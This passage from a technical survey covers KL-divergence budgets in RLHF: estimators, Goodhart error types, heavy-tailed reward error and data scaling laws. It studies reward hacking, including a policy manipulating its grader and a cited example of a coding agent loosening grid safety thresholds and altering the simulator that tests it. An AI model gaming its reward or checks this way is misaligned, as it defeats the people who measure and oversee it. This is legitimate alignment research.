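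Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could in principle be as efficient as best-of-n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the exact solution of the KL-constrained problem as responses get longer. That proof assumed a simplified language model without memory, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extended the connection to models with memory. The extra KL in real training runs must therefore come from how algorithms such as PPO approximate the solution.

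The exact solution reweights responses by their reward alone, so two responses with equal reward keep their relative odds. PPO can't be this selective because it adjusts weights that affect every response. An update that makes one good answer more likely can also change the phrasing of many others. PPO also learns from limited batches, so it can reinforce a phrase that appeared in good answers by chance. These side effects add a lot of KL. A policy that selected as well as best-of-64, but also made ten of the fifty-fifty wording choices the same way every time, would be 10.1 nats from the reference policy instead of 3.2.

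The two methods also add KL at different rates. Doubling $n$ adds at most 0.69 nats, because best-of-n always draws from the original policy. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled it. One would expect this from a policy that keeps moving in the same direction, since its distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ then grows at a constant rate.

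A plot of gold reward against proxy reward doesn't show changes that don't affect the proxy reward, which helps explain why reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked so similar on that plot in the 2022 experiments. Even on that plot, reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward.

Nothing guarantees this resemblance. If proxy and true reward were both Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, selecting for the proxy until KL reached 10 nats would raise the proxy by 4.5 standard deviations and true reward by 2.2. At 13.3 nats, a trained policy could raise the proxy by the same amount without improving true reward at all, because training need not preserve the correlation between the two, as selection does. The similar curves are therefore evidence about how PPO behaved on InstructGPT's prompts, and another algorithm or task might not produce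 them.

### Per-token and whole-response KL

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The log-ratio of a whole response is therefore a sum over tokens, and so is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

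Here $T$ is the length of the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A policy that drifts by 0.01 nats per token moves 0.5 nats over a 50-token summary and 100 nats over a 10,000-token reasoning trace. A limit of 10 nats allows 0.2 nats per token in the summary but only 0.001 in the trace. A reasoning model that is still improving at 100 nats has therefore not necessarily extended the 2022 budget tenfold, because its responses may be hundreds of times longer than the summaries that budget was based on. Length can also change during training, and a policy that learns to write twice as much doubles its KL even if its drift per token stays the same.

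A per-token average corrects for length but doesn't show where the change happened. The 100 nats in the reasoning trace could come from a slight shift in every token, or from 20 tokens at 5 nats each, perhaps the ones that determine which method to try.

Implementations differ on whether to sum or average the KL over a response's tokens. The sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* sums the log-ratios over each response. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a training loss that averages the KL penalty over each response's tokens. With averaging, the summary and the trace incur the same penalty, although the trace has 200 times the whole-response KL.

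### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence of whole responses exactly, since the sum runs over every response the model could give. Training software estimates it from responses the policy generates. Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) compares three estimators, now known as k1, k2 and k3. All three use the ratio $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the reference policy's probability for the sampled response or token divided by the trained policy's.

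| Estimator | Formula | As a measurement | Average gradient if differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log\rho$ | unbiased, can be negative | zero |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ | biased, never negative | correct |
| k3 | $\rho-1-\log\rho$ | unbiased, never negative | that of the reversed KL |

In the earlier example, where the policy moved from an even split between A and B to 90% A, the true divergence was 0.37 nats. The k1 estimate is 0.59 when the policy draws A and −1.61 when it draws B, while k3 gives 0.14 and 2.39. Over the policy's draws, k1 and k3 both average 0.37, but k2 averages 0.28.

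The advantage of k3 over k1 is largest when the policies are close together. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, and that of k3 was 1.4 times. At 0.5 nats, k1's was 2 times the true value and k3's was 1.7 times.

At larger distances k3 can be much worse than k1. If a token has probability 0.5 under the reference policy and 0.001 under the trained one, $\rho$ is 500 and k3 is about 493. The trained policy draws that token once in a thousand times, and an estimate that misses it will usually be too low. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured this effect with GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The true divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1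 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability.

Their own estimator still samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then sums these values. It is unbiased, never negative and at least as precise as k1, and it reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. It also improved training. They fine-tuned 18 models with this estimator and 18 with k1, using a range of penalty weights. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator. Some of reinforcement learning's wasted KL may therefore come from a noisy penalty, but this cannot explain the waste that Gao and colleagues saw, because their main runs used no KL penalty.

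### Errors in the penalty itself

An estimator of KL divergence can be accurate on average and still give the wrong gradient. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy alters both the log-ratios and how often each response appears. Differentiating an estimate on responses already drawn captures only the change in the log-ratios. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, from the reference policy to the trained one. This still pulls the policy back toward its starting point, but training settles on a different compromise between reward and distance.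 Of the three, only k2 gives the right gradient, even though its estimate of the divergence is biased.

A loss that adds up separate penalties for each token introduces a further error. It leaves out how an early token affects the KL of later tokens, so at best it gives part of the whole-response gradient.

Stiennon and colleagues already used this remedy in 2020, when they subtracted the log-ratio from the reward. This use of k1 gives the correct gradient as long as the responses come from the current policy. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, instead puts k3 in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs, and putting k3 in the reward made it collapse. Training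 was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. With a light penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with k1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than the one trained with k3 in the loss. The reward in these experiments came from checking the final answer, so they do not show how the choice affects overoptimization against a learned reward model.

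Large training runs often update the policy on responses from a slightly older version of it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that even k2 gives a biased gradient in this case. DeepSeek's developers multiply k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older version's, which corrects the gradient for each token. They report that plain k3 put enormous weight on tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and that this destabilized training.

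### When budgets are comparable

Peak KLs from two runs are comparable if the runs use the same algorithm, start from the same reference policy, have similar prompts and response lengths, and report whole-response KL from a reliable estimator. The 2022 experiments met these conditions, so differences between their peaks could show the effect of a better reward model.

Two runs of the same recipe may not be comparable if they use different software. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one recipe gave different results in three common training libraries because their defaults for combining token losses differ, and recommends recording the KL estimator and where it enters the objective. Changing the reference policy also affects the comparison. Suppose a developer trains a policy for 10 nats, makes the result the new reference and trains for another 10. If $d$, the square root of the KL,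 adds up across the two stages, as Gao and colleagues assume for repeated rounds of RLHF, the final policy is 40 nats from the original one, although the KL measured in each stage never exceeded 10.

Peak KL is a poor basis for comparing runs that use different algorithms or produce responses of very different lengths. The highest true reward each run reaches is more informative, provided the same people or gold model judge every run.

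## Kinds of reward error and which of them cap the budget

An inaccurate reward model does not always have a peak KL. Some errors only slow the rise of true reward, while others eventually reverse it. A few are so extreme that even a tiny KL budget gives little protection.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguished four ways that optimizing a metric can go wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues later applied these categories to reward models.

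Regressional error is random noise in the reward model's scores. If annotators labeled some examples carelessly, the model may score some responses a little too high and others a little too low. Noise has probably raised the score of the highest-scoring response, so its true reward is usually lower than its score.

Extremal error appears when optimization reaches responses unlike those in the training data. If the training answers ran up to 300 words and longer ones were always better, the reward model may keep rewarding length at 3,000 words, where extra length makes answers worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

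Causal error arises when a reward model rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers may check their facts and cite sources, so a reward model can learn to favour citations. A policy that adds citations but checks no facts then earns proxy reward without improving its answers.

Adversarial error requires a policy that manipulates its reward model, for example by working out which model is grading it and writing text to mislead that model.

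### Noise wastes nats but creates no peak

Write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and Gaussian, a response with proxy reward $u$ has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward. If true reward and error vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward only 2 points above average, and error accounts for the other 2 points. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward, however strict the selection. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for error of any distribution, provided the error stays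 within a small enough bound.

The noise still lowers the Gaussian ceiling on true reward from $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations to $\rho\sqrt{2K}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. Matching a perfect reward model therefore takes $1/\rho^2$ times as much KL. If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, $\rho^2$ is one half, so a policy needs 20 nats to gain what it would gain with 10 under a perfect reward model.

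*Embedded Agency* calls regressional error the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. In the example, the discount reduces 4 points to 2. But discounting every score by the same fraction doesn't change which response scores highest, so the policy wastes as many nats as before. The discount improves selection only if we know that some scores are noisier than others.

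### What the coefficients might mean

Gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, so Gaussian noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of the coefficient $\beta$ in their fitted laws, to extremal error. On that reading, larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$ because they are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects $\alpha$ with regressional error. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the laws for gold reward. The difference between the proxy reward's slope and $\alpha$ would be the part of the optimization that selected noise.

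The amount of training data makes this reading of $\beta$ plausible. The proxies were trained on 90,000 comparisons, which contain at most 180,000 responses, and only about three of those would rank in the top 1/60,000 for their prompts. At $n$ = 60,000, the proxies were therefore used to select among responses of a kind almost absent from their training data.

The interpretation of $\alpha$ is less certain. In the Gaussian model, the slope of true reward depends on $\rho$, so a more accurate proxy should have a larger $\alpha$. But a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy in the reinforcement learning runs, and those proxies surely differed in accuracy. In those runs, $\alpha$ may mostly reflect how much KL PPO adds through changes unrelated to reward.

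Gao and colleagues also leave open the possibility that true reward fell because the noise had a distribution their formula doesn't cover. Noise with a heavy enough tail can make true reward rise and then fall, even if the noise is independent of quality.

### Heavy-tailed error

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit does not protect against such errors. They construct a policy that gives extremely overrated responses a very small share of the time and otherwise responds as before.

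Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy. For $x$ = 1,000,000, that is one response in a trillion. A new policy gives such responses one time in a thousand, which adds at least about 1,000 to the average proxy reward. If a policy moves a share $a$ of its probability onto responses that had probability $q$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$a\log\frac{a}{q}=0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\approx 0.02\ \text{nats}$$

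The gain can stay the same while the cost shrinks toward zero:

| Error above | Share of responses | Added proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | at least about 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | at least about 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | at least about 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | at least about 1,000 | 0.00003 |

If the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, then 0.02 nats could raise its average by at most 0.2.

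For language models, the theorem requires only that proxy reward be heavy-tailed under the reference policy with a finite mean, that each token extend the text, and that the reward depend only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. Then for any target average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy meets the target within the budget. If true reward is light-tailed, meaning not heavy-tailed, a small enough KL budget can barely change its average, so the policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while its responses are hardly better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds whether or not the error is independent of true reward.

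Their theorem for light-tailed error is much more encouraging, but it assumes that the error is independent of true reward, that true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, and that proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, true reward grows without limit as developers loosen the KL penalty. This follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{U/\lambda}$, where $U$ is proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Since proxy reward is the sum of true reward $V$ and error $X$, this factor equals $e^{V/\lambda}$ times $e^{X/\lambda}$. Because the error is independent of true reward, $e^{X/\lambda}$ does not change the distribution of true reward. True reward therefore improves exactly as it would under a perfect reward model with the same penalty, and the error only adds to the KL.

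An exponential tail is a borderline case. It counts as light, but when the penalty is weak enough, the average of $e^{X/\lambda}$ is infinite and no optimal policy exists. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied selection with an independent exponential error and a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain point, stricter selection neither raised nor lowered the true reward.

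### Whether training finds the bad policies

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but training might not reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both its reward and its KL than to settle on one of these policies. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, within which a policy can make its hacks more extreme by giving up either some quality or some of the hacks. Once the proxy reward is very large, giving up quality lowers that reward much less than giving up hacks does.

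One experiment tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, treating a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. PPO trained the policy with a penalty adjusted to aim for a KL of only 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the", then filled its responses with the word as proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the experiment shows only that PPO can find such a policy when nothing limits the score.

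They also simulated best-of-n, with $n$ up to 65,536, drawing true reward and error independently from various distributions. In most cases the error had half the standard deviation of the true reward. With Gaussian error, true reward kept rising. With heavy-tailed error from lognormal or Student's t distributions, it rose and then fell. In five of the six combinations, it peaked at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000, or about 4 to 6 nats. With Lévy error, which has an even heavier tail, selection barely helped. Because independent error can also produce a rise and fall in gold reward, that pattern is not enough to identify extremal error.

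### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Llama 2 7B-chat wrote 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for them were approximately Gaussian. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also approximately Gaussian, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues consider the Llama text the more realistic test because nobody uses a random policy as a reference.

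The measurements were of tails in the reward, while the theorem for light-tailed error concerns the error. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely, since a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled out by a heavy-tailed true reward. The number of samples is a greater limitation. A trick that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses would have less than a 2% chance of appearing among 16,000, yet a trained policy could use it in every response with a KL divergence of less than 14 nats.

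A search algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score found a sequence that scored 2.24 at best, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Using it in 1% of responses would use 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Keeping only high-scoring responses would raise the average far more for the same KL.

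This calculation suggests judging how dangerous a new trick is by the points it gains per nat. A trick that adds $r$ points and has probability $q$ under the reference policy gains roughly $r/\log(1/q)$ points per nat, provided $q$ is far smaller than the share of the optimized policy's responses that use it. The best sequence found for Starling gains about 0.002 points per nat, while the trick in the construction with an error of 1,000,000 gains about 48,000. Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so they could not rule out a trick with a much higher ratio.

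### Errors that depend on quality

Gold reward should never fall if reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, but it did fall in 2022. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true reward, since optimizing a policy toward large errors may activate features of the reward model that people dislike. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

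Best-of-n can test whether reward errors depend on response quality. Of two responses with the same error, the better one has the higher proxy reward. If errors are independent of quality, selection therefore favours better responses at every level of error, and the average true reward can't fall below the reference policy's, even with heavy tails. If the average true reward under best-of-n falls clearly below its starting point, some errors must depend on quality.

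Dependent errors can do damage without a heavy tail or any average bias. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores any response more than one standard deviation from the mean perfectly, and gives every other response a Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 1 takes about 1 nat and gives an average true reward of about 0.74. Keeping only those above 4 takes about 4 nats, and the average drops to about 0.32. A mediocre response with a lucky error is now much more common than an excellent one. (The paper gives the average under unlimited selection as zero, but it is 1, because the better mediocre responses need less luck.)

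The type of dependence matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, considered true reward and error that are jointly Gaussian and correlated. Expected true reward then changes in a straight line with proxy reward, and the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}$$

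The slope is positive whenever true reward varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high when true reward is low. For example, if true reward has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers expected true reward by a quarter of a point, starting from the first. Because a straight line can't rise and then fall, a peak under light-tailed errors requires the relationship between proxy and true reward to change as optimization proceeds. Extremal error fits this description well, although in the example of lucky mediocre responses the relationship changes while the policy still produces familiar responses.

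Heavy tails combined with dependence can be worse than either alone. In another model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true reward is never negative and averages 1, and worse responses tend to have larger errors. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, responses with an error above 10 have an average true reward of 0.01, compared with 1 if the error were independent of true reward. With a lighter tail of $1/x^3$, the average falls further, to 0.001, so the thickness of the tail doesn't by itself determine the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true reward falls without limit because extreme errors are most common among the worst responses, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality.

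### Optimizing over large outcome spaces

A reward model might be unsafe to maximize even if it is accurate on everything its developers test, because nobody can test every outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information about human preferences a reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it.

Marklund and colleagues use two kinds of ignorant robot as baselines. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose, which is probably disastrous. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these two baselines.

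Their main theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy reward $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward $r^*$ of each outcome lies between −1 and 1 and is independent of every other outcome's. It is also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. Avoiding catastrophe then requires

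$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information the proxy contains about the true reward. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximizes the best reward chosen without any information, and $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The divergence between the two coins reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. In the factor $1/p$, $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. Since most specific outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the reward must identify many safe alternatives.

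For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and $p$ is one in a billion. The divergence is 2.3 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about the true reward. One comparison records at most one bit, and the 2022 proxies learned from 90,000 comparisons. But a pretrained reward model also learns about human preferences from its pretraining text, and the theorem doesn't determine how many bits that text supplies.

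The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, which is unrealistic because learning that one outcome is bad normally tells us about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the bound hardly shrinks, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. This argument depends on how broad the groups are. An agent could keep a power grid running in almost any environment, so if all outcomes in which the grid runs were equally good, $p$ would be close to 1 and a few bits would suffice. But they may not be. In the paper's example, a coding agent reduces the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the grid keeps running until there is a catastrophic blackout.

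The theorem implies little about ordinary RLHF on single responses. If an outcome is just the text of a response, a policy can produce any outcome with certainty, so $p$ is 1 and the bound is again only a few bits. The bound becomes demanding when developers reward an agent for consequences in a complex environment, where the agent can find routes to a high score that the developers never considered.

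Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which supports limited optimization. However little information a designer can provide, some combination of proxy and KL penalty gives a policy that does better than the best uninformed one, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. This implies that a useful KL budget can exist even when unlimited optimization would be catastrophic. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the budget or guarantee that any particular reward model has one. It also measures KL from uninformed policies, while RLHF starts from an already competent language model.

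### Better reward models and bounds on optimization

More and cleaner labels reduce regressional error, which lets a policy gain more true reward from the same number of nats. To reduce causal error, a developer can add comparisons that separate a feature from the quality it usually accompanies, such as a well-cited false answer paired with an uncited true one. Reducing extremal error requires training the reward model on data closer to the optimized policy's responses. This can move the peak in true reward to a higher KL, but further optimization can again reach responses outside the new data.

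A tight enough bound on the proxy's error for every available policy would remove the need for a KL limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy's value for each of these policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, maximizing the proxy loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. The proxy can overrate the policy it selects by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. But developers measure a reward model's error on a sample of responses, and a small average error on that sample doesn't guarantee a small error for every policy that optimization can reach.

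If errors follow a power law, improving the proxy's accuracy may enlarge the budget very slowly. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for this case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with true reward can safely be used to select the top 14% of candidates (about 2 nats). Selecting the top 1% (4.6 nats) requires a correlation of 0.99995, and 10 nats would require a correlation within about one billionth of 1.

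Clipping the reward is a more direct remedy for heavy tails. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can change its average proxy reward by at most 0.2, so a small KL budget again limits how much the policy can exploit the proxy. Clipping doesn't make the reward more accurate, though, and a policy with a larger budget can still exploit errors below the cap. Clipping also discards information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

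For adversarial error, measurements on today's policies may poorly predict the budget for stronger ones. A reward model that withstood 40 nats of optimization by a weak policy might fail at a much smaller KL with a stronger one.

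## How much preference data a larger budget needs

A reward model trained on more comparisons has fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but the 2022 experiments did not establish a law for how the useful KL budget grows with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). They argue that with $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Raising the budget far above $\log M$ would then bring no further gain, and each additional nat of useful budget would multiply the number of comparisons needed.

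### Why the limit is logarithmic

The theory replaces the language model with a selection problem. It assumes a large universe of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer picks $M$ pairs of responses before knowing anything about their rewards or the prompt, and annotators compare them. The reference policy chooses among the candidates without any knowledge of rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy sees the comparisons before it chooses, but must stay within $K$ nats of the reference policy. Its gain over $\mu$ then satisfies

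$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ in this bound comes from the Gaussian ceiling on the gain possible with any KL budget. The data term has a separate proof. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, whose expected reward is still $\mu$. A policy can therefore raise its expected reward above $\mu$ only by choosing responses that appear in the data.

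Even with perfect knowledge of those candidates, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The gain is at most the average of $Z$. For any positive $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the candidates in the data, where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$. There are at most $2pM$ such candidates on average. Each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at least 1, so

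$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The exponential function is convex, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the proof of the KL ceiling, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Choosing the best $t$ gives the bound. The logarithm reflects how slowly the best of many Gaussian draws improves as the number of draws grows. The best of a thousand is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only 4.9. The proof doesn't use the accuracy of the labels, so the bound also holds for noisy annotators.

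Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to the bound. They use the $M$ comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the ranked responses at random and chooses the best. When $M$ and $K$ are large, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Because of the square root inside the logarithm, the useful budget grows only half as fast as $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues call the two bounds tight because the gains they allow differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$, but that is a factor of 2 in nats, which squares the data needed for a given increase in budget.

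In this model, optimizing the proxy too far stops improving true reward but doesn't reduce it. The proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so any response missing from the data scores $\mu$. The model leaves out the extremal errors that can make optimization harmful.

### The price of ten more nats

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about $\log(pM)$, so adding 10 nats requires $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as many comparisons. A developer with 90,000 comparisons, as in the 2022 experiments, would need about 2 billion to go from 10 nats to 20. If the useful budget grows only as half of $\log M$, the same increase requires $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as many.

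| Comparisons | Extra nats if the budget grows as log M | Extra nats if it grows as half of log M | Rise in the reward ceiling, starting from 10 nats (log M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 0.7 | 0.35 | 3% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 22,000 times | 10 | 5 | 41% |

The ceiling on improvement grows only with the square root of the KL budget, so 22,000 times the data would allow at most 41% more improvement, as the last column shows. If the law holds, buying more labels of the same kind is a poor way to extend the budget.

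### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they split into 300 pairs per prompt for the gold model to label. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$.

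For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 0.990, while $\sqrt M$ reached 0.803 and $M$ only 0.571. Replacing best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses, gave a similar result. When labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 0.954 against 0.951.

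The experiment is strong evidence against growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it barely separates $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a small margin for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. With the 4-billion-parameter proxy and reweighting, for example, $R^2$ was 0.970 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 0.963 for $\log M$.

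The proof doesn't explain why the proxies improved. In the selection model, a policy can gain only from responses that appeared in a comparison, but the test prompts were new, so almost none of their responses had appeared in one. The proxies must have generalized from similar responses, which is impossible if all rewards are independent. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but they don't measure its value. The observations therefore support the logarithmic curve better than the theorem does.

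Some of the improvement with larger datasets may also have come from longer training. Each proxy was trained for one pass over its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Making several passes over the small datasets, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022, would have tested this.

The experiment also didn't test KL budgets as large as the ones considered here. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and every response came from the untrained reference policy. The fitted curves describe how high gold reward gets, but not the KL at which it peaks. The figure of 22,000 times more data for 10 more nats is therefore an extrapolation from theory. It also applies only to comparisons collected in advance, but developers can collect new ones as the policy changes.

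### What repeated rounds could achieve

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, optimize the policy again, and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to predict the result, assuming that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ adds up across rounds.

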